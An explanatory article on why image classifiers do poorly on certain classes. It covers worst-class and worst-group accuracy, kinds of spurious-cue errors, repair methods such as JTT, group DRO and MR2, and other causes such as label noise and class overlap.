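# Raising accuracy on an image classifier's worst classes by removing spurious correlations

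## What are a classifier's worst classes, and what is a spurious correlation?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list of classes, such as "tench", "butterfly" or "fireboat". Developers usually make one by training a neural network on a large set of labelled images, adjusting its weights to minimise the average error over all of them. The literature calls this standard method empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The average error can be very low even when the classifier gets most images of one class wrong. One possible cause is a spurious correlation between the class and some cue, such as a watermark or a kind of background, that often appears with the class in the training images but isn't part of what defines it. The classifier then comes to depend on the cue. Researchers have tried to find such cues and remove their influence to raise accuracy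 on the classes where a model does worst.

### The two parts of a classifier

*NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023), a paper about debugging trained networks, divides a classifier into a feature extractor and a decision layer. The extractor, which is nearly the whole network, turns the image into a list of D numbers called features. Each feature measures how strongly some visual pattern is present. The network learns these patterns during training and nobody chooses them, so a feature may not match anything a person would name, and one feature can respond to several different patterns.

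The decision layer, or last layer, turns the features into one score per class, the logit. For class i the logit is

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{ij} f_j + b_i$$

where f_j is the value of feature j, w_ij is the weight of that feature for class i, and b_i is a constant called the bias (some papers leave it out). A feature with a positive weight counts in favour of the class and one with a negative weight counts against it. All classes share the same features, but each class has its own row of weights. A ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, has 2,048 features, so with 1,000 classes its last layer holds about two million weights.

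The classifier returns the class with the highest logit. A mistake therefore needs only one rival class whose logit exceeds that of the correct class. To get probabilities, the classifier passes the logits through the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Converting logits to probabilities never changes the order of the classes. Training uses the probabilities because the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class.

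### Measuring the weakest classes

The class accuracy of class i is the share of that class's own test images that the classifier labels correctly, a quantity also known as recall. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, build two further measures on it. Worst-class accuracy is the lowest class accuracy among all classes. Worst-k accuracy is the mean of the k lowest:

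$$\text{worst-}k = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in K} \mathrm{Acc}_i$$

where K is the set of the k classes with the lowest accuracy. An invented example with three classes shows why anyone would want these measures.

| Class | Test images | Correct | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| Cat | 450 | 432 | 96% |
| Fox | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 937 | 93.7% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 93.7%, but it gets 35 of the 50 foxes wrong. Its worst-class accuracy is therefore 30%, and its worst-2 accuracy is 63%. The average barely reflects the errors on foxes, partly because there are so few foxes. Equal class sizes do not help much when there are many classes. With a thousand classes of equal size, a class at 0% lowers the average by only 0.1 percentage points.

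Class accuracy is also easy to inflate. Raising the bias of "fox" far enough makes the classifier label every image "fox", which brings that class to 100% accuracy and the other two to zero. A gain for a weak class therefore means little unless we also know how much accuracy the other classes lost.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a standard dataset of a thousand object classes, reaches 100% accuracy on its best class and 16% on its worst. They treat the training data as class-balanced, so a shortage of images is not the obvious explanation. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so 16% is eight correct images, and one more would add two points. With so few images, each score is noisy, and the lowest of a thousand is partly bad luck. A class chosen for its low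 score will therefore tend to do a little better on fresh images even if the classifier is unchanged.

Averaging over more classes gives a steadier figure. Zhu and colleagues sort the classes by accuracy and divide them into thirds. For a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ImageNet, the easiest third averages 88.5% and the hardest 52.6%. A vision transformer with extensive pre-training raises overall accuracy from 71.7% to 80.4%, but its hardest third still averages only 62.7%.

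Average accuracy can also rise without any improvement in the weakest classes. Shao and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text description of each class. When the descriptions were only class names, one version of CLIP scored 64.1% on ImageNet overall but 0% on ten of the classes. Combining many wordings of each description raised overall accuracy to 68.2%, but worst-5 accuracy stayed at 0%.

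### Spurious and core features

A classifier can do badly on a class for reasons such as wrong labels, near-identical neighbouring classes, or a misleading cue. Misleading cues are spurious features, which the classifier uses to recognise a class even though they are not among the core features that define it. Ju and colleagues give the example of the fireboat, a vessel for fighting fires, which training photographs often show with a jet of water. The vessel's shape is a core feature, while the water jet is spurious because a fireboat with its pumps off is still a fireboat.

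Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, define spurious correlations as patterns that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the true labelling rule. They give examples from ImageNet, where most "butterfly" images also show flowers and most "tench" images show an angler holding the fish. Standard training does not discourage the use of such a cue, because using it lowers the average error on the training data. The resulting errors occur on images where the cue is missing or appears beside something else.

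### Why a group is not a class

Most experiments on spurious correlations measure accuracy on groups, and the numbers are easy to misread as class accuracies. A group is the set of images that share both a class and an attribute. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The two classes are waterbirds and landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class is on the matching background, so the background predicts the class very well. In the test set, half of each class is on land and half on water.

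Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, give the accuracy of standard training on each of the four groups.

| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% |

(Anyone who looks up the image counts should know that Kirichenko and colleagues print these four numbers against the wrong groups, as do Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*.)

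Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among all groups, is 72.6% here. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds, so the accuracy for each class is the mean of its two group accuracies. This gives 86.3% for landbirds and about 84.5% for waterbirds, the worst class. Liu and colleagues report a higher average accuracy for the same model, 97.3%, because papers on this dataset usually weight each group by its share of the training images.

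The same model scores 97.3%, 84.5% or 72.6%, depending on the measure. The 84.5% is its accuracy on waterbirds, which depends heavily on the test set. If the test set had the same 95-to-5 mix as the training data, waterbird accuracy would be 95.1%, and the class accuracies would show no obvious problem.

The same dilution affects ordinary photographs. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces, and the usual task is to recognise blond hair. Liu and colleagues found that a model was 47.2% accurate on blond men and 89.1% accurate on blond women. Only 1,387 of the 24,267 blond training images show men. On a test set with the same proportions, the model would score about 87% on the blond class as a whole, although it fails on more than half of the blond men.

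When each class is divided into groups, its accuracy is the average of its groups' accuracies, weighted by group size. Worst-group accuracy therefore cannot exceed worst-class accuracy. A large gain on the worst group may raise the accuracy of its class only slightly, especially if the larger group in that class loses accuracy.

Researchers have had decent reasons to focus on groups. A classifier that does well on every group cannot be relying heavily on the cue that separates them, so Idrissi and colleagues regard raising worst-group accuracy as a way to reduce dependence on spurious correlations. The standard benchmarks are another reason. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, observe that the standard datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, have two classes with two groups each. With only two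 classes, there is hardly a "worst class" to study. ImageNet has plenty of weak classes, but researchers cannot compute worst-group accuracy on it until they decide which cue matters and label images for it.

Joshi and colleagues built datasets with four classes to test whether the methods generalize. On one of them, SpuCoSun, standard training reached 96.0% accuracy on average and 29.3% on the worst group. Balancing the groups during training raised the worst group to 69.9% but cut the average to 79.1%. That average gives most weight to images with the usual cue, so most of the 17-point loss came from images the classifier used to get right.

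### Remedies that skip the diagnosis

Several common remedies change how a model is trained without anyone inspecting what it has learned. Class weighting multiplies the loss on each image by a factor set by its class, often the inverse of the class's frequency, so that rare classes count for more. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced focal loss, which multiplies the loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class and γ is a setting. Images the model already classifies well then count for little. At γ = 2, an image with p = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its ordinary loss. Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu and colleagues, briefly trains a first model, then trains a second on data in which the training images that the first got wrong appear many times. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), from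 Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss on the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss.

Group DRO requires some prior diagnosis, because somebody must already suspect the cue to label every training image by group. JTT needs group labels only on a smaller validation set, which developers use to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues instead chose the settings by average accuracy, which needs no group labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% achieved by standard training.

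Liu and colleagues report that, with group labels for tuning, JTT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.7%, and group DRO raised it to 91.4%. Average accuracy fell by about four points in each case. The JTT figures guarantee a much smaller gain for the worst class. If accuracy is at least 86.7% in every group, it is at least 86.7% in every class, so worst-class accuracy rose from about 84.5% to at least 86.7%. That is a gain of at least about two points, compared with 14 for the worst group.

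Some of the reported gains over standard training may also come from a poorly tuned baseline. On Waterbirds, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% when Sagawa and colleagues ran it with default settings. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, kept the best by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and got 85.5% from standard training. With the same tuning, JTT scored 85.6%, class-balanced sampling (a close relative of class weighting) 86.1%, and group DRO 87.1% with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Careful tuning had removed almost all of JTT's advantage on that dataset. The differences were larger on CelebA, where standard training scored 79.7%, class-balanced sampling 82.9% and group DRO 86.9%, while JTT scored lower than standard training, at 75.6%.

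There is less evidence on weak classes as such, and it is not encouraging. Zhu and colleagues tested JTT and Sagawa and colleagues' DRO on datasets with balanced classes and measured accuracy on the hardest third of the classes. On CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, standard training scored 56.7%, JTT 56.2% and DRO 57.2%. On ImageNet, with a pre-trained CLIP model, standard training scored 56.4%, JTT 55.7% and DRO 57.2%. Zhu and colleagues were presenting a rival method, and more tuning might have helped the older ones, but DRO gained less than one point on each dataset and JTT lost accuracy, compared with double-digit gains on Waterbirds. Weighting classes by inverse frequency cannot help on balanced data, because classes of equal size get equal weight.

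## How does a spurious correlation lower the accuracy of one class?

A spurious cue can cause errors in three ways. The classifier may miss images of a class because the usual cue is absent (a missing cue). It may choose the wrong class because the image shows a cue it associates with that class (a rival's cue). It may also predict a class from the cue alone, when the image contains no object of that class (class extension). These errors need different fixes, and class extension may not lower any class's test accuracy.

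### A missing cue

Many training photographs of otters show water. A classifier can therefore learn to count water as evidence for "otter", which makes it less accurate on otters on land. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) defines the spurious gap as a class's accuracy on images with its usual cue, such as water, minus its accuracy on images without that cue. The paper estimates this gap by ranking a class's images by how strongly the cue appears, then comparing accuracy on the top few with accuracy on the bottom few.

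Suppose that in photographs of a fireboat, the vessel's shape adds 3 to the "fireboat" logit and the water jet adds 4, while the "lifeboat" logit is 5. When the pumps are on, the "fireboat" logit is 7 and the classifier labels the photograph correctly. Without the jet, the "fireboat" logit is only 3, so the classifier predicts "lifeboat" instead.

Deleting the jet's weight would not help with the pumps-off photograph, because the jet feature is already near zero there and the logit would stay at 3. The logit for the photograph with the jet would fall from 7 to 3, so the classifier would get both wrong. The spurious gap would close only because the easy image had become as hard as the other one. If the vessel's shape added 6 instead of 3, the classifier would get both right without the jet. Fixing errors caused by a missing cue therefore requires making the classifier use the core features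 more, which usually means retraining at least the last layer.

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) gives a real example from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The model in the paper reports which objects an image contains, rather than a single class. It detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in images that also showed a person, but only 41.2% in images without one.

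A gap like this doesn't prove that the person is the cause, because photographs without people may differ in other ways, such as having a smaller racket. Plumb and colleagues therefore covered the person with a grey box in images that contained both a person and a racket. The model's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time. Some of those changes may be due to the grey box itself, which is unusual in a photograph, but this is better evidence than the gap alone.

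It is also hard to guess from the training data which cues a model will use. Plumb and colleagues found that their model relied on people to detect toothbrushes, although people are no more common in toothbrush images than in all images (54% of each). In a separate experiment, they varied how often the two objects in each of 13 pairs appeared together in training. For five of the pairs, even a nearly perfect correlation did little or no harm to the model's accuracy on balanced data.

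Missing cues still cause errors in newer models that answer questions about images. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, recognised an average of 96.9% of objects per COCO class when their strongest cue was present and 86.4% when it was absent. The gap between these averages is probably a little too large, because Hosseini and colleagues tried many candidate cues for each class and kept the one with the largest gap.

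### A rival's cue

Water jets appear in ImageNet's photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) found that classifiers associate the jet with "fireboat" and mislabel many fountains as fireboats. The paper calls such a cue a spurious shared feature. The "fountain" class loses accuracy because of a weight in the "fireboat" row of the classifier's final layer.

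Another invented example shows the effect of deleting that weight. Suppose the "fireboat" logit is 2 × vessel shape + 2 × water jet, and the "fountain" logit is 2 × stone basin + 1 × water jet.

| Image | Shape | Basin | Jet | "Fountain" logit | "Fireboat" logit | "Fireboat" logit without the jet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fountain with a tall jet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Distant fireboat | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
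| Nearby fireboat | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 6 |

At first the classifier gets the fountain wrong and both fireboats right. Once the jet no longer counts towards "fireboat", it gets the fountain right but the distant fireboat wrong, because "fireboat" now scores 2 for that image and the wrong class scores 3. The classifier gets two of the three images right both before and after the change.

Deleting the jet's weight for "fireboat" went too far here, because the jet still counted towards "fountain" and so became evidence against "fireboat". Reducing the weight from 2 to 1 would have made the jet count equally for both classes, and the classifier would have got all three images right. Raising the jet's weight for "fountain" from 1 to 2 would have the same effect between these two classes, but it would also make the classifier more likely to answer "fountain" for geysers and anything else that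 sprays water. For this reason, it is usually better to change the rival class's weights.

The spurious gap can be negative when a cue is more strongly associated with another class. Car wheels almost always appear with a car, and Wang and colleagues found that models use the car's body as a cue for "car wheel". Yet the models they tested were on average 54.2 points less accurate on the wheel images where this cue was strongest. A car's body is a core feature of ImageNet's car classes, so the classifier tends to choose one of those instead. They found negative gaps in 15.7% of the 357 classes they studied. Of the spurious features they identified, 63.8% were core features of another class, so this kind of error could arise in many places.

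Some of these errors are due to the labels rather than the classifier. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the images with the strongest cues contained objects from more than one class. For example, "car" is a reasonable answer for a photograph that shows a whole car, even if the official label is "car wheel".

A cue can also directly lower the target class's score. Cats appear in about 4% of COCO images but only about 1% of images with a tie, and Plumb and colleagues found that the presence of a cat made their model less likely to predict a tie. In a classifier's last layer, this would be a negative weight in the target class's own row, so the repair would be made in that row.

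### Class extension

A bird feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds, and part of one is visible in another 15%. Neuhaus and colleagues showed that several classifiers label a feeder as a hummingbird when there is no bird in the picture. They call this a spurious class extension. The classifier should predict a class only on images that contain it, but it also predicts the class on images that contain only the spurious cue, such as the feeder.

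A classifier can rely on a spurious cue without misclassifying any test image. "Bird feeder" isn't one of the thousand ImageNet classes, so no test image has that label. Most test images that show a feeder also show a hummingbird, so the cue helps the classifier label them correctly. To find the errors, Neuhaus and colleagues had to collect separate images of cues without the objects, a dataset they named Spurious ImageNet.

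The same cue can cause a classifier to assign a class to images that belong to another class. Neuhaus and colleagues found photographs of bees on a feeder that classifiers labelled "hummingbird". Bees are an ImageNet class, so each such photograph in a test set would lower the accuracy of "bee". An empty feeder would not lower any class's accuracy, although a user who photographed one would still get a wrong answer.

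Class extension is easier to measure when a model can output "no". An ordinary classifier always chooses one of its classes, so its test set usually contains no images that belong to none of them. Hosseini and colleagues asked models whether a given object was present in images that did not contain it. Qwen3.5 wrongly output "yes" for 0.3% of COCO images without the strongest cue and 6.8% of those with it. LLaVA wrongly detected birds in pictures of feeders, much as the ImageNet classifiers had done.

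### How much accuracy can a repair add?

For a missing cue, a short formula gives the largest gain that closing the gap can bring. Let q be the share of the class's test images that show the cue, a₁ the accuracy on those images, and a₀ the accuracy on the rest. The class accuracy is

$$A = q\,a_1 + (1-q)\,a_0$$

If a repair raises a₀ to a₁ and changes nothing else, the class accuracy becomes a₁. The gain is therefore

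$$a_1 - A = (1-q)(a_1 - a_0)$$

which is the spurious gap multiplied by the share of images without the cue.

Suppose 60% of a class's images show the cue (q = 0.6), and the classifier gets 70% of those right (a₁ = 0.7) but only 20% of the others (a₀ = 0.2). Its accuracy on the class is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. Raising a₀ to 0.7 adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 20 points. If the class has 50 test images, 30 show the cue and 20 don't. The classifier gets 21 of the 30 and 4 of the 20 right, and raising a₀ increases the 4 to 14.

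This assumes that the repair does not lower accuracy on the images with the cue. In general, the change in class accuracy is q times the change in a₁ plus (1 − q) times the change in a₀. Every repair in the next table starts from 70% accuracy with the cue and 20% without it, and closes the gap completely.

| Share of images with the cue | Accuracy on both kinds after repair | Class accuracy before | Class accuracy after | Change in points |
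|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 20% | −30 |
| 95% | 70% | 67.5% | 70% | +2.5 |
| 95% | 65% | 67.5% | 65% | −2.5 |

Plumb and colleagues warn about extreme cases like the 30-point loss, in which a method can bring the gap to zero by making the classifier equally bad on both kinds of image. They observe that repairs generally trade some accuracy where the cue helps for some accuracy elsewhere. Each point lost on images with the cue cancels 1.5 points gained on images without it at q = 0.6, and 19 points at q = 0.95.

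The loss of accuracy can be severe if the classifier has learned little besides the cue. In ImageNet's "puck" images, the puck is tiny or out of sight, and ice hockey players and the edge of the rink fill most of the picture. Neuhaus and colleagues concluded that one otherwise strong classifier had never learned to recognise the puck itself. It would therefore have almost nothing to identify a puck by in an image without the players and the rink.

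*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even on a balanced dataset, where each label appears equally often with each value of the feature, so the feature carries no information about the label. Removal can also make a model more dependent on other spurious features. The paper's mathematical results are for a simple linear model, but experiments with non-linear models, including on CelebA, showed similar effects. The paper also describes a training method that removes such features without affecting overall accuracy.

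Closing a large accuracy gap can add little to accuracy on ordinary test data. About 99% of COCO's tennis racket images also show a person. If the test set has the same proportion, the model detects 86.1% of all rackets, and closing the whole 45.4-point gap between images with and without people would add only 0.45 points. Losing half a point on the images with people would more than cancel that gain. If half the test set's racket images had no person, closing the gap could add 22.7 points.

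The formula also limits how many of a very weak class's errors a missing cue can explain. Since a₀ cannot be negative, a₁ cannot exceed A/q. If a class has 16% accuracy, like the worst ImageNet class reported by Zhu and colleagues, and 60% of its test images show the cue, then accuracy on those images is at most 27%. Raising accuracy on the other images to the same level would add at most 11 points to the class accuracy. The classifier must therefore be failing on most of the images that show the cue for some other reason. A missing cue could account for most of the errors only if most of the test images lacked it. For example, if 20% of the test images showed the cue, accuracy could be 80% with it and zero without it, which also gives a class accuracy of 16%.

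### Why can reliance fall while accuracy stays the same?

A classifier relies on a cue to the extent that the cue moves its logits, but accuracy changes only when a different logit becomes the highest. In the example with the water jet, deleting the jet's weight cut the nearby fireboat's lead over "fountain" from 9 to 3, which left the prediction unchanged. The predictions for the other two images changed, one from wrong to right and the other from right to wrong. Over a whole test set, many such changes can cancel out in the overall accuracy, even if some classes gain and others lose.

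Sometimes a repair only replaces one mistake with another. Suppose the fountain image in that example had also scored 5.5 for "geyser". The classifier would have chosen "fireboat" before the repair, with a score of 6, and "geyser" after it, because 5.5 is higher than the 5 for "fountain". The image would be misclassified both times, so the accuracy of "fountain" would be no higher.

If the problem is class extension, the test set may contain no images that the repair could help the model classify correctly. This probably partly explains the results of SpuFix, a repair by Neuhaus and colleagues that removes a cue's positive contribution to the logit of the class wrongly tied to it. SpuFix reduced many ImageNet models' reliance on such cues but changed the accuracy of most by no more than 0.1 points.

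Plumb and colleagues argue that a repair can't be judged on the original mix of images, because the cue usually helps there. They measure accuracy separately on images with and without the cue, and on a balanced mix in which half of each kind of image shows it. In one test, the model had to tell runways from streets and had come to rely on aeroplanes. Their repair, which adds edited images to the training data, shrank the average gap between runway images with and without aeroplanes by 82%. Average precision, a score that combines how many runways the model finds with how many of its finds are correct, rose from 48.9 to 83.2 on the balanced mix and fell from 95.0 to 92.8 on the original mix.

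The runway task was unusually favourable. When Plumb and colleagues repaired 29 spurious patterns in COCO at once, the corresponding gaps shrank by 14% on average. Average precision rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on the balanced mixes and fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on the original mix.

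## When is a class weak for some other reason?

Finding a spurious cue in a weak class does not prove that the cue caused the errors. The labels may be wrong, or the class may overlap with another class or look very similar to one. The class may also have too few training images, or unusually varied ones, and some training methods work poorly for certain classes. Removing the cue does not fix any of these problems.

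In *Classes Are Not Equal*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found large differences in accuracy between classes on eight datasets and with several kinds of network. They concluded that the differences depend heavily on the training data, because different networks showed similar patterns on the same dataset. Better networks helped the weakest class only slightly. On ImageNet, a vision transformer scored 83.6% overall against 77.8% for a ResNet-50, but the lowest class accuracy rose only from 16% to 20%, or two more images out of 50.

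### Wrong labels and overlapping classes

Wrong labels in a test set limit the score a classifier can get. If 10 of a class's 50 test images really show something else, a perfect classifier scores 80% on that class. Wrong labels in the training set cause the classifier to learn the wrong thing, but the test score remains trustworthy.

Food-101, a dataset of photographs of 101 kinds of food, has noisy training labels and cleaner test labels. According to the supplement to *Classes Are Not Equal*, the dataset's creators reviewed the 250 test images per class by hand but deliberately left the 750 training images per class uncleaned. The flaws in the training images are mostly intense colours, but some labels are wrong. Low accuracy on a Food-101 class is therefore probably a real failure of the classifier, though wrong training labels may have contributed to it.

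Labels can also be ambiguous because classes overlap. The ImageNet class on which the ResNet-50 scored 16% was "screen". ImageNet also has a "monitor" class, and many photographs would fit either, so many of the 42 errors may be defensible. The supplement gives "velvet" as another hard class. People make bags and clothes out of velvet, so a photograph with that label may also show an object that has its own class. Merging such classes, or accepting more than one label per image, would deal with these errors.

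### Similar classes

Two quite distinct classes can still be hard to tell apart. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) tested a classifier of 78 dog breeds. They remark that errors in low-performing models of this kind often come from underfitting (not learning even the training data well) or class confusion rather than from shortcuts, their word for reliance on spurious cues.

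The remark is plausible but not strong evidence. Chen and colleagues did not count the dog model's errors by cause. They looked for spurious features only in their face and car models, because deciding which features matter for a breed takes expert knowledge. The dog model was also 87.9% accurate, so it wasn't especially weak.

Aircraft are a clearer example of very low accuracy on similar classes. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on FGVCAircraft, a dataset of about a hundred aircraft variants. The model averaged 65.7% accuracy on the easiest third of the variants and 8.4% on the hardest. Small differences between variants could cause such errors without any misleading cue, but we cannot rule one out from the averages alone.

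### Too few examples

A network that sees few images of a class may never learn that class's core features. One way to test this is to start from a network already trained on a larger dataset. The supplement to *Classes Are Not Equal* compares a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on each of five datasets with one that started from ImageNet weights.

| Dataset | Images per class, training and test together | Worst-class accuracy from scratch | Worst-class accuracy from ImageNet weights |
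|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | about 200 | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| StanfordCars | about 83 | 31.0% | 40.0% |
| Flowers102 | 40 to 258 | 4.7% | 50.0% |
| FGVCAircraft | 100 | 9.0% | 39.3% |
| Food-101 | 1,000 | 55.2% | 48.4% |

Worst-class accuracy rose on all four of the smaller datasets, including by 45 points on Flowers102. It fell by seven points on Food-101, which has far more images per class, but that may be chance, since a smaller network, ResNet-18, gained eight points there. The large gains suggest that a shortage of images was a big part of the problem on the small datasets. They don't prove that any particular class improved, because a different class may be the worst one afterward.

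A class can also be weak because it has fewer training images than other classes. Zhu and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. With standard training, accuracy on the hardest third of the classes was 5.4%. Logit adjustment raised it to 15.6% by subtracting the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from its logit. This lowers the most common class's logit by about 4.6 (ln 100) relative to the rarest class's. Overall accuracy rose from 37.7% to 41.9%, although accuracy on the easiest third fell from 69.6% to 66.9%.

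### Variety within a class

ImageNet's classes have nearly equal numbers of images, so its weak classes need another explanation. Cui and colleagues first examined the classifier's last layer. Rare classes tend to have smaller rows of weights in this layer, which lowers their logits. Retraining the layer on a balanced sample evens out the row sizes and raises the rare classes' accuracy. On ImageNet, the rows were already about the same size, even though accuracy varied widely between classes.

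Cui and colleagues also tried classifying images without a learned last layer, by comparing their features with those of the nearest training images. From this and similar tests, they concluded that the problem was in the features. Images of hard classes had more varied features than images of easy ones. An ostrich looks much the same in most photographs, whereas velvet may be a dress, a bag or a dog's coat. More varied features are more likely to overlap with those of other classes, and the network confused more classes with a hard class than with an easy one.

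This evidence does not rule out spurious cues. Two rows can be the same size while one puts most of its weight on a core feature and the other puts it on a water jet. Comparing an image with its nearest neighbours doesn't help, because a fireboat with its pumps on may be closer to a fountain than to a fireboat with its pumps off. A cue that appears in only some of a class's images also adds to the spread of that class's features, so high spread may partly result from a spurious correlation.

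Even so, Zhu and colleagues built a training method on feature spread that does not look for cues at all. They call it MR2, for margin regularization. The margin of an image is the logit of its correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. MR2 demands a larger margin from some classes than from others, by dividing the logits by a number γ before calculating the cross-entropy loss. For class y,

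$$\gamma_y = \bar{c}\,\frac{K\,(\lVert \mu_y \rVert^2 + \lVert s_y \rVert^2)^{1/3}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 + \lVert s_k \rVert^2)^{1/3}}$$

where μ_y is the mean of the class's feature vectors, ‖s_y‖² is the average squared distance of its images from that mean, K is the number of classes, and c̄ is a setting that fixes the average of γ over all classes.

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2. With γ = 1 the loss is ln(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.13. With γ = 2 it is ln(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31, and the lead has to reach 4 before the loss falls back to 0.13. Training therefore pushes for a larger lead on classes with a large γ.

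The cube root comes from Zhu and colleagues' upper bound on the test error. Part of the bound grows with the sum over classes of a_k/γ_k², where a_k = ‖μ_k‖² + ‖s_k‖². If the average γ is fixed, raising γ for one class means lowering it for others. The sum is then smallest when a_k/γ_k³ is the same for every class, so γ_k must be proportional to the cube root of a_k. For example, a class with eight times the a_k of another gets twice the γ_k.

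MR2 adds a second penalty when two images of the same class have features too far apart. Zhu and colleagues compared the whole method with standard training, using a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and a pre-trained CLIP model on ImageNet.

| Classes | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, MR2 | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, MR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 84.5% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| Middle third | 71.0% | 73.8% | 78.3% | 79.7% |
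| Hardest third | 56.7% | 61.9% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| All | 70.9% | 73.9% | 75.2% | 76.9% |

The hardest third gained 5.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.2 on ImageNet, and no third lost accuracy. The best of the 13 other methods compared added 1.0 and 0.9 points. Zhu and colleagues ran each experiment three times and report standard deviations of 0.4 points or less. The hardest third gained only 1.1 to 2.4 points on five specialised datasets.

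They also report per-class accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, after training on a tenth of its images. Accuracy on the worst class, "cat", rose from 62.5% to 71.6% without anyone naming a spurious feature, and the other nine classes improved too. However, these gains come from a deliberately small training set, and with the full set the accuracies were too high to be informative.

It is less clear whether MR2 works because it corrects for spread. Spread is only one part of a_k, the average squared length of a class's feature vectors. Zhu and colleagues report that on ImageNet ‖s‖ is on average about a third of ‖μ‖, so spread makes up only about a tenth of a_k. CLIP scales all its feature vectors to length one, so a_k is the same for every class. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a different measure of length for CLIP, and the hardest classes still improved.

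Their CIFAR-100 tests of each part separately are more helpful. Giving every class the same γ left accuracy on the hardest third of classes at 56.5%, about the same as standard training, while setting γ class by class raised it to 60.4%. The penalty on distant features, which acts on spread directly, raised it to 58.8% by itself. So spread probably matters, but much of the gain comes from the formula for γ, which measures something broader than spread.

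MR2 is still a strong alternative to cue-based repair. If general-purpose training can raise accuracy on the hardest classes by three to five points, a similar gain after removing a cue is weak evidence that the cue caused the low accuracy. A fair comparison would give both methods the same starting model and the same images. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MR2 does not address wrong labels or classes that appear together, so a class with those problems would need a different fix.

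### Data augmentation and other training choices

Developers often train classifiers on altered copies of each image, typically cropped, flipped or recoloured. This practice, called data augmentation, can remove what distinguishes a class. For example, a classifier trained on recoloured fruit is less likely to learn the difference between a lemon and a lime.

Zhu and colleagues cite *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) as showing that augmentation and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, can severely reduce accuracy on certain classes. Cui and colleagues, however, found that augmentation helped hard classes more than easy ones. In Zhu and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, AutoAugment, a stronger form of augmentation, raised accuracy by 1.1 points on the hardest third of classes and 0.8 points on the easiest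 third.

These findings are compatible because the hardest third of ImageNet is about 333 classes, and their average accuracy can rise while accuracy on a few of them falls sharply. Augmentation may therefore be why a particular class is weak, even when it raises the average. Retraining with milder augmentation and measuring accuracy on that class alone would show whether augmentation is the cause.

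### Poor descriptions in CLIP

CLIP can also fail on a class because the class's text description is poor, even when the image features are good. Shao and colleagues tried to raise accuracy on the ten ImageNet classes where CLIP scored 0% with only class names as descriptions.

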